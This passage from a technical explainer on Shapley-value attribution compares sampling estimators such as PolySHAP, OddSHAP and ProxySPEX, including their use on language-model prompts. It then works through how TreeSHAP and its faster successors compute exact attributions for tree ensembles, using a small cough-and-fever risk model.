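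PolySHAP fits a polynomial with extra terms for products of features, then divides each product's coefficient equally among its features. In Model B, the coefficient of *cf* is 20, so the cough gets 25 + 10 = 35 and the fever 20 + 10 = 30. In their PolySHAP paper, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco prove that the estimates converge to the Shapley values whichever products one includes. Since paired KernelSHAP already covers products of two features, PolySHAP improves on it only by adding products of three. With 30 features, the single features, pairs and triples make 4,525 terms, and the regression needs at least that many coalitions to determine them. With 101 features, there are 166,650 triples alone.

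Fumagalli and colleagues reduce the number of terms in their estimator, OddSHAP. They split *v* into an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign between the two. They prove that the Shapley values depend only on the odd part and that paired sampling separates the parts. This also explains why, with paired sampling, fitting products of up to three features gives the same attributions as fitting products of up to four, which Fumagalli, Witter and Musco had observed but not proved.

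OddSHAP draws coalitions in pairs, trains decision trees on them to find the strongest odd interactions, and then runs a regression with only those interactions and the single features. By default, it allows one regression term for every ten coalitions. If there are fewer than ten coalitions per feature, it skips the regression and uses the trees' Shapley values. OddSHAP is consistent, but its own computation time grows with the cube of the number of coalitions.

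Fumagalli and colleagues compared these estimators on 30 predictions per dataset, with about 100 coalitions per feature. They took the true Shapley values from TreeSHAP or computed them by evaluating every coalition. The table below gives each method's mean squared error as a multiple of Leverage SHAP's. Lower is better, and because the errors are squared, 0.25 means half of Leverage SHAP's typical error. The last row gives Leverage SHAP's own error in the units of each dataset.

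| Estimator | Film reviews (14 features, 1,440 coalitions) | House prices (15; 1,722) | Breast cancer (30; 2,281) | Health survey (79; 5,864) | Crime (101; 11,126) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random feature orders | 8.1 | 16 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Leverage SHAP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trees, no correction | 4.7 | 0.10 | 13 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Trees with correction (RegressionMSR) | 0.40 | 0.04 | 9.4 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
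| PolySHAP with triples | 1.0 | 0.0009 | 1.3 | – | – |
| OddSHAP | 0.60 | 0.0015 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| *Leverage SHAP's error* | 0.000077 | 0.00034 | 0.000032 | 0.00062 | 0.75 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank, and its lead was clearest with 30 or more features. PolySHAP did very well on house prices but gained nothing on film reviews or breast cancer. The breast cancer test probably showed no gain because it had only half as many coalitions as terms for single features, pairs and triples.

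Four of the five models in the table are sets of decision trees, which favours the methods that use trees. The film review model is a neural network, and there OddSHAP's advantage over Leverage SHAP was modest. A competing method by Zhou and colleagues (2025) assumes that all interactions of five or more features are zero. Its error was about a seventh of OddSHAP's on the breast cancer trees, but 35 times OddSHAP's on the film reviews, because the neural network has strong interactions of that size.

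These budgets count coalitions, and each coalition requires one model evaluation per background row. With the 50 background rows that Fumagalli and colleagues used for the tabular data, 11,126 coalitions require about 556,000 model evaluations to explain one crime prediction. The SHAP library's default for that model is 2,250 coalitions, a fifth of the number tested. For the 30-feature cancer model, the default of 2,108 is close to the tested budget.

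The true values in such a benchmark depend on the value function. Fumagalli and colleagues filled in missing features from background rows, whereas the tabular tests in the PolySHAP paper used the training counts stored in the trees. The two methods give different true values, however closely an estimator matches either set.

### Less memory and no repeated draws

Adalina, the estimator of Li and colleagues, stores only a few numbers per feature, so it can be used when there are too many features to store the matrix *A* easily. It also subtracts a constant from *v* to avoid unnecessary noise. Shapley values depend only on differences in *v*, so adding 1,000 points to every risk score in Model B would leave them unchanged. But an estimator that averages over coalitions would become much noisier, because it would multiply its random coefficients by much larger numbers. The best constant to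 subtract is the average of *v* over the sampling distribution, which Adalina estimates from the same coalitions it uses for the attributions.

Li and colleagues prove that the required number of coalitions grows in proportion to the number of features. They give an explicit bound for the underlying estimator without the adaptive constant. Suppose a model with 30 features outputs a probability, and the total error across its attributions (the square root of the summed squared errors) should be below 0.1 with 95% probability. The bound is then about 300,000 coalitions, far fewer than the billion possible but about 140 times the SHAP library's default. The bound has to cover the worst possible model, so Covert and Lee's stopping rule is a better guide for a particular model.

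Adalina did well on a broad family of attribution measures related to the Shapley value in tests on 12 datasets with 32 to 3,072 features, mostly with 1,000 coalitions per feature. For the Shapley value itself, unbiased KernelSHAP was sometimes significantly better. It subtracts an amount that grows with coalition size, which can remove more noise than subtracting a constant. Someone who only wants Shapley values therefore has little reason to choose Adalina unless memory is limited.

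KernelSHAP's basic sampling can also draw the same coalition repeatedly, which adds no new information. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, avoids this by calculating how many coalitions of each size to take, then drawing that many different ones. He compared the method with shapr, an R package that already includes an improved KernelSHAP, by explaining a linear model of life expectancy 300 times. The estimates varied about as much as shapr's, both with 5 features and 14 sampled coalitions and with 16 features and 400 coalitions, so drawing without repeats brought no clear gain in accuracy.

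It did improve the error estimates. The usual way to estimate uncertainty is the *bootstrap*, which resamples the drawn coalitions and measures how much the result changes. A standard bootstrap doesn't account for the finite number of coalitions, so its uncertainty estimate can stay above zero even after KernelSHAP has evaluated every coalition. Aanes corrects for the share already drawn. In the study with 16 features, his error estimates were close to the actual variation between runs, while shapr's were too small for most features. With 5 features, his were sometimes slightly too small.

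### Language models

With a large language model, each coalition requires another prompt, which takes time and often costs money. The features can be the prompt's words or tokens (word fragments), so there may be hundreds or thousands of them. At the 100 coalitions per feature in the table above, explaining one output for a 1,000-token prompt would take 100,000 calls, or about 28 hours at one second per call.

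*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 adjectives in a prompt affect the accuracy of five language models, including OpenAI's o3 and gpt-4o-mini. The features were the adjectives, and *v* was 1 if the model answered a multiple-choice question correctly and 0 otherwise. With 285 questions and 200 coalitions per question, the study needed 57,000 prompts for each model, but that is only two coalitions per feature, a fiftieth of the budget in the benchmark above.

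A few adjectives seemed to have most of the influence, and they differed between models. The rankings of adjectives by influence had a correlation of 0.44 between o3 and gpt-4o-mini, but only 0.12 between phi-3 and Llama 3 70B and −0.04 between DeepSeek-R1 and o3. Malmqvist concludes that models from different developers respond to different words, which may be right, but sampling error also lowers correlations. The rankings use the average absolute attribution, so errors don't cancel: a wrong +0.05 and a wrong −0.05 both count as 0.05. Estimating the attributions twice for the same model, with different coalitions, would show how high a correlation to expect.

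The results also depended on where the adjective appeared in the prompt. For gpt-4o-mini, "academic" had an average attribution of −0.006 when the instruction came before the question and +0.009 when it came after. Some of this difference may be sampling error. But the wording of the prompt is part of *v*, so the two positions have different Shapley values, and more calls would only make each estimate more precise.

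SPEX (Kang and colleagues, 2025) and ProxySPEX (Butler and colleagues, 2025) reduce the number of calls by assuming that only a few interactions between features matter. Both represent *v* as a sum of terms, one for each group of features. A term is added or subtracted depending on whether the coalition contains an even or an odd number of the group's members. There are 2^*M* possible terms, but if nearly all are close to zero, one can find the important ones from far fewer than 2^*M* coalitions. ProxySPEX does this by training decision trees on the sampled coalitions and extracting the largest terms from them. OddSHAP uses the same procedure to choose its interactions.

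According to Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, ProxySPEX is more accurate than KernelSHAP with fewer than five coalitions per feature and about equally accurate with more. For the 1,000-token prompt, ProxySPEX is therefore more accurate below 5,000 calls, which would take about 83 minutes at one second each. With larger budgets, the assumption can reduce accuracy. In the film review test, which used about 100 coalitions per token, the uncorrected trees had 4.7 times the squared error of Leverage SHAP. These trees are equivalent to ProxySPEX with all its terms kept. The excerpts were only 14 tokens long, so this test can't show how the methods compare on prompts of ordinary length.

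## How does TreeSHAP compute Shapley values exactly in polynomial time?

TreeSHAP computes Shapley values without sampling coalitions because it uses a decision tree's structure to identify the features each output depends on. KernelSHAP uses only a model's outputs, so every additional coalition requires more model calls. If a tree's output depends on ten features out of a hundred, only those ten can share the credit for it, and TreeSHAP needs only eleven running totals to account for all 1,024 of their coalitions.

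### Trees, ensembles and cover counts

A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests on its features. Each test, or *split*, sends the input down one of two branches, and the route ends at a *leaf*, which holds the output. The tree's depth *D* is the largest number of splits on any route, so a tree has at most 2^*D* leaves. Model B's tree splits on cough first. For patients with a cough, it then splits on fever and outputs 90 if they have one and 10 if they don't. Patients without a cough get 0 whether or not they have a fever.

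A trained tree usually also stores the number of training examples that reached each point, called the point's *cover*. Suppose Model B's training data contained 100 patients, 25 of each kind. The cover is then 100 at the top, 50 at the fever question for patients with a cough, and 25 at each of the two leaves below that question. Dividing a point's cover by the cover of the point above it gives the share of patients who took that branch, which in Model B is always a half.

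Most practical tree models combine hundreds or thousands of trees in an *ensemble*. A random forest averages the outputs of its trees. *Gradient boosting*, used by the software packages XGBoost and LightGBM, trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones and sums their outputs. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) ranks tree-based models as the most popular non-linear predictive models at the time, so a fast method that works only on trees is still widely useful.

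TreeSHAP can explain one tree at a time because both kinds of ensemble are sums (an average is a sum divided by the number of trees). The value function *v* of a sum of trees is the sum of the trees' value functions. A marginal contribution is a difference between two values of *v*, and a Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, so a feature's Shapley value for the sum is the sum of its Shapley values for the individual trees.

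For example, a model that adds the outputs of Models A and B outputs 80 + 90 = 170 for the patient with both symptoms. The cough gets 30 points in A and 35 in B, so it gets 65 in the combined model. The fever gets 30 in each, so it gets 60. The average outputs are 20 and 25, so the combined base value is 45. The total is 65 + 60 + 45 = 170, which matches the combined model's output.

### The slow method

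The slow method described earlier walks down each tree once per coalition. At each split, it follows the patient's branch if the feature is known, or both branches, weighted by their covers, if the feature is missing. Each walk visits each of a tree's *L* leaves at most once, so covering all 2^*M* coalitions and all *T* trees takes O(*TL*2^*M*) time.

Filling in missing features from the covers gives *path-dependent SHAP*. According to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026), this variant is the most widely used because it takes so little computation, although it can give different explanations for two equivalent trees.

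The slow method repeats a lot of work, and writing *v* leaf by leaf makes the repetition visible. Take one leaf and one feature *j* on the route to it. Let *o*ⱼ be 1 if the patient's own value leads towards the leaf and 0 if it leads away. Let *z*ⱼ be the share of training examples that took the branch towards the leaf. A known feature contributes the factor *o*ⱼ and a missing one the factor *z*ⱼ. As Yang (2021), in *Fast TreeSHAP*, writes it, in slightly different notation, the value of a coalition is

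$$v(S)=\sum_{\text{leaves}} u \prod_{j\in S} o_j \prod_{j\notin S} z_j,$$

where *u* is the leaf's output and the products run over the features on the route to that leaf. With only the fever known, the leaf with output 90 has a factor of 1/2 for the cough and 1 for the fever, which gives 45. The leaf with output 10 has factors of 1/2 and 0, which gives nothing. The total is 45, as before.

If the route to a leaf never tests a feature, that feature has no factor at the leaf, and learning its value changes nothing there. Yang proves that averaging over the coalitions of the features on the route gives the same answer as averaging over the coalitions of all *M* features, so the leaf's calculation can leave out the untested ones. For a leaf ten splits down, the calculation covers at most 1,024 coalitions, even if the model has thousands of features.

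When a feature *i* on the route becomes known, its own factor changes from *z*ᵢ to *o*ᵢ and the other factors stay the same. Its marginal contribution at the leaf is therefore *u*(*o*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ) times the product of the other factors. TreeSHAP then only has to average that product over the coalitions of the other features, using Shapley's weights.

### All coalitions in one descent

TreeSHAP carries a separate total of these products down the tree for each coalition size. Lundberg and colleagues point out that a single total over all coalitions would fail because it mixes coalitions of different sizes, which Shapley's formula weights differently.

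One can get these totals without listing the coalitions, by multiplying out

$$(z_1+o_1y)(z_2+o_2y)\cdots(z_D+o_Dy).$$

Here *y* has no value of its own and only counts the known features. The number in front of *y*² is the sum of the products over all coalitions with two known features, and likewise for every other size. For the leaf with output 90, the expression is

$$\left(\tfrac12+y\right)\left(\tfrac12+y\right)=\tfrac14+y+y^2.$$

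With neither symptom known, a quarter of the training patients reach this leaf. With one symptom known, the share is a half for either symptom, and the two halves add up to 1. With both known, the patient is certain to reach it. Two features give four products and three totals, one for each number of known features, which saves little. Ten features give 1,024 products but only eleven totals. Sarpong and Commey also describe TreeSHAP as passing a polynomial down the tree and combining the results at the leaves.

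### Adding and removing a feature

TreeSHAP multiplies in one factor at each split on the way down. Lundberg and colleagues call this operation EXTEND. It also builds in Shapley's weights as it goes, so that nobody has to apply them at the end. If the route has *d* features after the new one joins, the total for *m* known features becomes

$$w'_m=\frac{d-m}{d+1}\,z\,w_m+\frac{m}{d+1}\,o\,w_{m-1}.$$

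The first term covers the coalitions where the new feature is missing, and the second covers those where it is known. After every split, the two fractions have multiplied each total by *m*!(*d* − *m*)!/(*d* + 1)!, which is the weight Shapley's formula gives to adding a feature to a coalition of *m* of the *d* other features.

At a leaf, that further feature must be the one TreeSHAP is scoring. To score the cough, TreeSHAP needs the totals for every feature on the route except the cough. UNWIND supplies them by dividing out the cough's factor. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so UNWIND can remove any feature on the route, including one that joined at the top. TreeSHAP adds up the remaining totals, multiplies the sum by *u*(*o*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ), and adds the result to the feature's attribution. It then repeats this for the next feature on the route.

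The pseudo-code in the 2018 paper divides by *l*, the length of the stored route, but the correct divisor is *l* + 1. Working code is therefore a safer source for anyone programming the algorithm. SHAP's readable Python implementation uses the correct divisor, as does the pseudo-code reproduced in *GPUTreeShap* (Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, 2020).

The 2018 paper explains the algorithm mainly through intuition and pseudo-code. Yang published a derivation for path-dependent SHAP in 2021, and *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) gave the first detailed proof for the variant that uses background data.

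### Cough and fever by hand

The calculation for Model B starts at the top of the tree with a single total of 1. On the branch for "cough", *z* is 1/2, and *o* is 1 because the patient has a cough. EXTEND replaces the single total with two totals, 1/4 for no known features and 1/2 for one known feature.

On the branch from there to the leaf with output 90, fever also has *z* = 1/2 and *o* = 1. The totals become:

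- no features known: 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/12
- one known: 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 × 1/4 = 1/6
- both known: 2/3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/3

To score the cough, UNWIND works backwards from the last of these lines. The 1/3 there is 2/3 of an earlier total, so that total was 1/2. The same total also supplied 1/12 of the 1/6 in the middle line. The other 1/12 is a third of the remaining earlier total, so it was 1/4. The totals without the cough are 1/4 and 1/2, which sum to 3/4.

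The 3/4 is an average over the two orders in which the features can become known. If the cough becomes known first, the fever is still unknown, and half of the training patients with a cough take the branch towards 90, which gives 1/2. If the cough becomes known second, the fever is already known and the patient is certain to take that branch, which gives 1. Learning of the cough raises the cough's own factor from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1/2, so this leaf adds 3/4 × 1/2 × 90 = 33.75 points to the cough's Shapley value.

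The leaf with output 10 needs the same steps, except that the patient's fever leads away from it, so *o* is 0 for the fever.

| Leaf's output | Totals for 0, 1 and 2 known features | Points for cough | Points for fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1/12, 1/6, 1/3 | 3/4 × (1 − 1/2) × 90 = 33.75 | 3/4 × (1 − 1/2) × 90 = 33.75 |
| 10 | 1/12, 1/12, 0 | 1/4 × (1 − 1/2) × 10 = 1.25 | 3/4 × (0 − 1/2) × 10 = −3.75 |
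| 0 (no cough) | not needed | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 35 | 30 |

The leaf with output 10 contributes −3.75 points to the fever's total because learning of the fever rules that leaf out. The contributions sum to 35 and 30, the same Shapley values found earlier by averaging over the two orders and by regression. TreeSHAP computes them without calculating *v* for any particular coalition.

### When a route tests the same feature twice

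Trees often split on the same feature more than once along a path. A path might test whether a patient's temperature is above 38°C and later whether it is above 39°C. If TreeSHAP treated these splits as two features, it would average over coalitions in which the temperature is known at one split and missing at the other, which makes no sense.

At every split, TreeSHAP therefore checks whether the feature is already on the route. If it is, TreeSHAP removes the earlier entry with UNWIND, multiplies its fractions by the new ones, and puts the feature back with a single EXTEND. Suppose half of the training patients are above 38°C and a fifth of those are above 39°C. On the route through both "yes" branches, *z* for temperature becomes 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10. For a patient at 39.5°C, *o* is 1 × 1 = 1, and for a patient at 38.5°C it is 1 × 0 = 0.

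Mitchell and colleagues merge repeated splits on a feature before the calculation starts, storing each route as one range per feature. This works because each split only narrows the range of values that can reach the leaf. For example, "above 38°C" followed by "not above 39°C" becomes the range from 38 to 39°C.

### Where the D² comes from

EXTEND and UNWIND each update one total per coalition size. With at most *D* features on a route, either operation takes O(*D*) time.

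A tree with *L* leaves has *L* − 1 splits. TreeSHAP calls EXTEND once at each split and leaf, sometimes with an UNWIND for a repeated feature, and these calls take O(*LD*) time for the whole tree. The work at the leaves takes longer. At each leaf, TreeSHAP calls UNWIND once for every feature on the route, up to *D* times, and each call takes O(*D*). That makes O(*D*²) per leaf, O(*LD*²) per tree and O(*TLD*²) for the ensemble. Without UNWIND, TreeSHAP would have to rebuild the totals from scratch for every feature at every leaf, which would take O(*D*³) per leaf.

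The running time no longer depends on the number of features *M*. Memory use is still O(*D*² + *M*), because the program stores one attribution per feature. The *D*² term arises because each level of the descent keeps its own copy of the route, so that changes on one branch don't affect the other.

### How much time this saves

Lundberg and colleagues timed TreeSHAP on an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 input features. If every tree is full, *L* is 1,024. The slow method then needs about

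$$TL2^M = 1{,}000\times 1{,}024\times 2^{100}\approx 1.3\times 10^{36}$$

steps, and TreeSHAP about

$$TLD^2 = 1{,}000\times 1{,}024\times 10^2\approx 10^{8}.$$

TreeSHAP explained one prediction in 0.08 seconds. At the same number of steps per second, the slow method would take about 3 × 10^19 years. The formulas behind this estimate leave out constant factors, but no plausible constant would make up a difference of 28 orders of magnitude.

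Nobody would run the slow method on 100 features, so KernelSHAP is a more relevant comparison. With the SHAP library's default of 2,248 coalitions and 100 background rows, KernelSHAP needs about 225,000 model evaluations. Each evaluation passes through 1,000 trees with up to ten splits, so the total is about 2.2 billion splits. TreeSHAP needs roughly a twentieth of that and has no sampling error. Their results would still differ somewhat, because KernelSHAP fills in missing features from the background rows, while this variant of TreeSHAP uses the covers.

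The running time depends mostly on the number of leaves, which can double with every extra level. Yang timed the original TreeSHAP on one processor core, using random forests of 100 trees trained on the census income data. Explaining 10,000 predictions took 2.4 seconds at a maximum depth of 4, 61 seconds at 8, 480 seconds at 12 and 1,806 seconds at 16.

For full trees, the formula would predict a 65,536-fold increase in running time from depth 4 to depth 16, but the measured increase was about 750-fold. A full tree of depth 16 would have 65,536 leaves, more than the 48,842 people in the dataset, while Yang's memory figures imply that the largest tree had fewer than 2,000. The worst-case formula therefore greatly overstates the running time for deep trees on a dataset of this size. But half an hour for 10,000 predictions is still slow for a company with millions of customers, and later versions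 of the algorithm are designed mainly for such workloads.

### The older Saabas method uses only one order

Before TreeSHAP, the usual way to explain a single prediction of a tree ensemble was the Saabas method. Ando Saabas's package treeinterpreter splits each prediction into a "bias" and one contribution per feature, which always sum to the prediction. When Lundberg and Lee published the first version of TreeSHAP in 2017, XGBoost used the Saabas method for its built-in explanations.

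As the patient moves down Model B's tree, the average output rises from 25 to 50 at the cough question and to 90 at the fever question. The Saabas method therefore gives the cough 25 points and the fever 40, while TreeSHAP gives them 35 and 30.

The three averages are *v* with nothing known, with the cough known and with both known. Saabas's numbers are therefore marginal contributions, but for only one order, the order in which the tree splits on the features. The method uses the order with the fever first for Model A but not for Model B. The cough's score falls from 40 in A to 25 in B because the change of order takes away more points than the change in the model adds.

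Using only one order also gives more credit to splits near the bottom of a tree. Suppose there are ten independent symptoms, each present in half of patients, and a model outputs 1,024 for patients with all ten and 0 for everyone else. The tree splits on one symptom at a time. For a patient with all ten, the average output starts at 1 and doubles at every split. The Saabas method therefore gives 1 point to the first symptom, 2 to the second and 512 to the last. The Shapley value is 102.3 for each symptom, because all ten affect the output equally.

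In return, the method needs only one walk down each tree, or about 10,000 splits for the model with 1,000 trees, compared with TreeSHAP's 10^8 steps. The SHAP library still offers it as an "approximate" option, though according to the SHAP documentation it places too much weight on lower splits and lacks the consistency guarantee. Both methods produce numbers that add up to the prediction, so checking the sum won't reveal the difference.

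Lundberg and colleagues also compared the two methods on an XGBoost model trained to score the sentiment of tweets about airlines, with 1,686 words as features. For each of 2,928 test tweets, they took the feature with the most negative attribution and replaced its value with the value from a random training tweet. If the attribution is right, the predicted sentiment should rise. The total rise was largest when they chose the feature by its SHAP value, ahead of Saabas and three measures that rank features for the whole dataset. The test somewhat favors SHAP, because SHAP treats a missing feature in a similar way to replacing its value at random.

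The other comparison grouped people by their attributions and measured how much of the variation in the model's output the groups accounted for. Groups based on SHAP values accounted for more than those based on Saabas values for census incomes, and clearly more for cognitive scores in Alzheimer's disease.

They also asked 34 people recruited online to divide the credit in Model A, where having both symptoms raises the risk from 20 to 80. The most common answer was the even split that SHAP gives. Fewer people gave more to the fever, and fewer still gave more to the cough, as the Saabas method does. Model A treats its two symptoms identically, so an even split is the obvious answer. The survey didn't test whether people would also agree with 35 and 30 in Model B.

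### Interaction values

A single Shapley value per feature doesn't show how much of the credit comes from features acting together. In Model B, as in the PolySHAP example, 20 points come from the combination of the two symptoms, and the Shapley values of 35 and 30 each include 10 of those points.

*SHAP interaction values* report this part separately. For a pair of features *i* and *j*, Lundberg and colleagues first define the extra effect of having both, given a coalition *S* of other features:

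$$\nabla_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S).$$

They then average it over coalitions, with weights from an extension of the Shapley value to pairs, and give half to each feature. These weights amount to averaging within each coalition size first and then over the *M* − 1 possible sizes:

$$\Phi_{ij}=\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{s=0}^{M-2}\bar\nabla_{ij}^{(s)},$$

where the barred term is the average extra effect over all coalitions of *s* other features.

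What is left of a feature's Shapley value after subtracting all its interaction values is its *main effect*. In Model B, the only possible *S* is the empty coalition, and the extra effect is 90 − 50 − 45 + 25 = 20. The result is a small table:

| | Cough | Fever | Sum (Shapley value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Fever | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The main effects are on the diagonal, each row adds up to a Shapley value, and the whole table adds up to 65.

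TreeSHAP can compute such a table without a new algorithm. The extra effect of a pair is the difference between what the cough contributes when the fever is known and what it contributes when the fever is missing. TreeSHAP therefore runs twice, once with the fever fixed as known and once with it fixed as missing, and the difference is halved. The cough gets 45 in the first run and 25 in the second, so the result is 10. The program never adds the fever to the stored route. Where the tree splits on the fever, the program follows only the patient's branch if the fever is known, and weights both branches by their covers if it is missing.

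Repeating this for every feature takes O(*TMLD*²) time, so the running time again depends on the number of features. With 100 features, each prediction requires 200 runs and produces a table of 10,000 numbers. At 0.08 seconds per run, that takes about 16 seconds. Mitchell and colleagues note that computing interaction values can take far more time and memory than training the model. They reduced the time to O(*TLD*³), which helps when *D* is much smaller than *M*.

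Lundberg and colleagues used the values on a model of mortality risk, trained on 9,932 Americans followed for up to 20 years. People with the same blood pressure received quite different attributions for it. Most of the spread came from the interaction with age, because high blood pressure raised risk more for younger people in the model. Lundberg and colleagues then subtracted the interactions, which left nearly the same main effect for people with the same blood pressure.

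### What TreeSHAP needs from the model

TreeSHAP is not model-agnostic, because it needs every split, threshold and leaf output, and the path-dependent variant also needs the covers. Someone who can only send queries to a bank's credit model can't use TreeSHAP to explain it, even if the model is a forest. People with access to the model usually can, since the SHAP library supports XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and most of the tree models in scikit-learn.

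TreeSHAP can also be used to explain other kinds of models by training a tree ensemble to imitate them and running TreeSHAP on the imitation. Yang mentions MASHAP, which does this with XGBoost. The resulting Shapley values are exact for the imitation, but their accuracy for the original model depends on how closely the imitation matches it. RegressionMSR also fits trees to use TreeSHAP, but it then estimates the part that the trees missed.

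Even for tree ensembles, the exact method explains only the sum of the trees' outputs. In a two-class XGBoost classifier, this sum is the *log odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two classes. The classifier then converts the log odds into a probability with a nonlinear function. By default, the SHAP library explains the log odds. Their attributions can't be converted into changes in probability one by one, because each change depends on which attributions have already been added. Suppose the base value is 0, which corresponds to 50%, and two features have attributions of +2 and +1. The total of 3 corresponds to 95%. The +2 raises the probability by 38 percentage points if it is added first, but by only 22 if it is added second.

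The library can explain probabilities directly only with the interventional variant, which uses background data instead of the covers. A scikit-learn random forest avoids the problem because its trees output probabilities, and their average needs no conversion.

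## How much faster has TreeSHAP become, and is it still exact on a computer?

TreeSHAP's running time no longer doubles with every extra feature, but it still grows with the number of trees, leaves and rows to explain. In *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) timed the SHAP package on KDD Cup 1999, a standard dataset for detecting network intrusions. The package took 51 minutes to explain three million rows for an XGBoost model of only 100 trees of depth 6. Larger models take much longer. For a model with 10,000 trees up to 16 levels deep, *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* reports 52 seconds to explain 1,000 pictures of clothes. At that speed, a million pictures would take more than 14 hours.

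Interventional SHAP, which fills in missing features from background data, is even slower, because the original algorithm pairs every row it explains with every background row. The KDD Cup test used 4.9 million background rows, which makes about 15 trillion pairs. Nadel and Wettenstein estimate that the SHAP package would take eight years.

### Storing results that many rows share

At a given leaf, patients differ only in which splits on the route send them towards it. The route to Model B's leaf with output 90 has two splits, so there are four possible patterns. At this leaf, the cough gets 33.75 points if the patient has both symptoms, 11.25 with only a cough, −33.75 with only a fever and −11.25 with neither. Once a program has stored these four numbers, it can look up the cough's points at this leaf for any number of patients.

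Version 2 of Yang's Fast TreeSHAP works this way. It cuts the time per prediction from O(*TLD*²) to O(*TLD*), and on the KDD Cup data it took 6.2 minutes instead of 51. But its table has to cover 2^*D* patterns for a leaf at depth *D*: 64 at depth 6, 65,536 at depth 16 and more than a billion at depth 30. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 in *QuadraSHAP* on forests of depth 20 trained on film reviews. It hit their time limit of 300 seconds, while ordinary TreeSHAP took 27 milliseconds per review. Version 1 stores no such table, but it reduces the number of steps only by a constant factor.

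GPUTreeShap, by Mitchell and colleagues, does the same arithmetic as TreeSHAP but processes many routes through the trees at once on a graphics processor (GPU). It explained the KDD Cup rows in 7.9 seconds.

### Millions of background rows

Interventional SHAP can use stored patterns too. For each split on the way to a leaf, there are four possibilities:

- Only the patient's value leads towards the leaf, so the feature must be known.
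- Only the background row's value does, so the feature must be missing.
- Both do, so the feature makes no difference.
- Neither does, so no coalition reaches the leaf.

The patient with both symptoms reaches Model B's leaf with output 90. If the background row has neither symptom, both features must be known to reach it, so they share the 90 points equally. If the background row has only a fever, the cough gets all 90. The cough gets nothing from the other two kinds of row. With all four patients as background data, the cough's average is (45 + 90 + 0 + 0)/4 = 33.75 points.

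Many background rows have the same pattern, so a program can count each pattern once and reuse the counts for every patient. With *n* rows to explain and *m* background rows, the work grows with *n* + *m* instead of *n* × *m*. PLTreeShap (Zern and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, and Nadel and Wettenstein's Woodelf does the calculation with lookups and matrix products, which run quickly on ordinary processors and GPUs. For the KDD Cup data, the time fell from eight years to 44 minutes with PLTreeShap, and to 162 seconds with Woodelf, or 16 seconds on a GPU. For a smaller dataset about card fraud, it fell from an estimated ten days to 245 seconds, and then to 12 seconds.

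These tests used trees of depth 6, which suit the method. Three of the four possibilities at a split can still reach the leaf, so the number of pattern pairs grows as 3^*D*, from 729 at depth 6 to 14 million at depth 15. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduced the factor to 2^*D*. It was 33 times as fast as the best earlier method at depth 12 and 162 times at depth 15, and it can handle trees up to depth 21.

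Users of the SHAP package may not notice the problem. According to Nadel and Wettenstein, the package uses only 100 rows of a larger background dataset. Since version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, SHAP has logged a message when it does this.

### From coalition sizes to a probability

TreeSHAP applies Shapley's weights through its totals for each coalition size, but there is another way to get the same weights. Suppose each feature becomes known at a random moment between 0 and 1, independently of the others. All orders are then equally likely, as the Shapley value requires. If the cough becomes known at moment *p*, each other feature is already known with probability *p*. The cough's Shapley value is therefore its expected contribution at a given *p*, averaged over all values of *p* from 0 to 1.

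At a leaf with output *u*, a feature contributes the factor *z* when it is missing and *o* when it is known, as before. A feature that is known with probability *p* therefore contributes (1 − *p*)*z* + *po* on average. The leaf gives feature *i*

$$u\,(o_i-z_i)\int_0^1\prod_{j\neq i}\bigl[(1-p)z_j+p\,o_j\bigr]\,dp$$

points, where the product runs over the other features on the route. For the cough at the leaf with output 90, the fever's factor is (1 + *p*)/2. Its average is 3/4, and 3/4 × 1/2 × 90 = 33.75 again.

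The product is a polynomial in *p*, and *Gauss–Legendre quadrature* can average a polynomial from its values at a few fixed points. With *n* points, the average is exact for polynomials of degree up to 2*n* − 1. A route that tests *d* different features gives a polynomial of degree at most *d* − 1, so *d*/2 points (rounded up) are enough. Model B needs only one point, *p* = 1/2.

The earlier model with ten symptoms needs five points to give the exact Shapley value of 102.3 for each symptom. One point gives 38.4, two give 96.5, and three give 102.2.

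*TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) used this approach in TreeGrad-Shap, with enough points for an exact answer. Quadrature-TreeSHAP followed in May 2026. For single features it does the same calculation, but with eight points for every tree, and it also covers interactions of any order. It keeps a running product for each of the eight values of *p*, starting at 1 at the top of the tree, and multiplies each product by the new feature's factor at every split. On the way back up, it adds the results of the two branches and divides out the split feature's factor to get that feature's share. The number of steps per split doesn't depend on the tree's depth, so the running time is O(*TL*).

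### Are eight points enough?

Eight points give an exact answer for routes with up to 16 different features and an approximation, usually a very good one, for longer routes. On the nine models that both methods could handle, one of which had routes with up to 48 different features, the eight-point results differed from TreeGrad-Shap's by less than 2 × 10⁻¹¹. XGBoost returns attributions with about seven significant digits, so a difference this small would not be visible in its output.

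No theorem guarantees this for every tree. Suppose a patient's values lead away from a leaf at 40 different features. Apart from constant factors, the integrand is then (1 − *p*)^39. Its integral is 0.025, and eight points give 0.02485, an error of 0.6% in that leaf's contribution. This should rarely matter, because the patient would have to be unusual in 40 ways at once.

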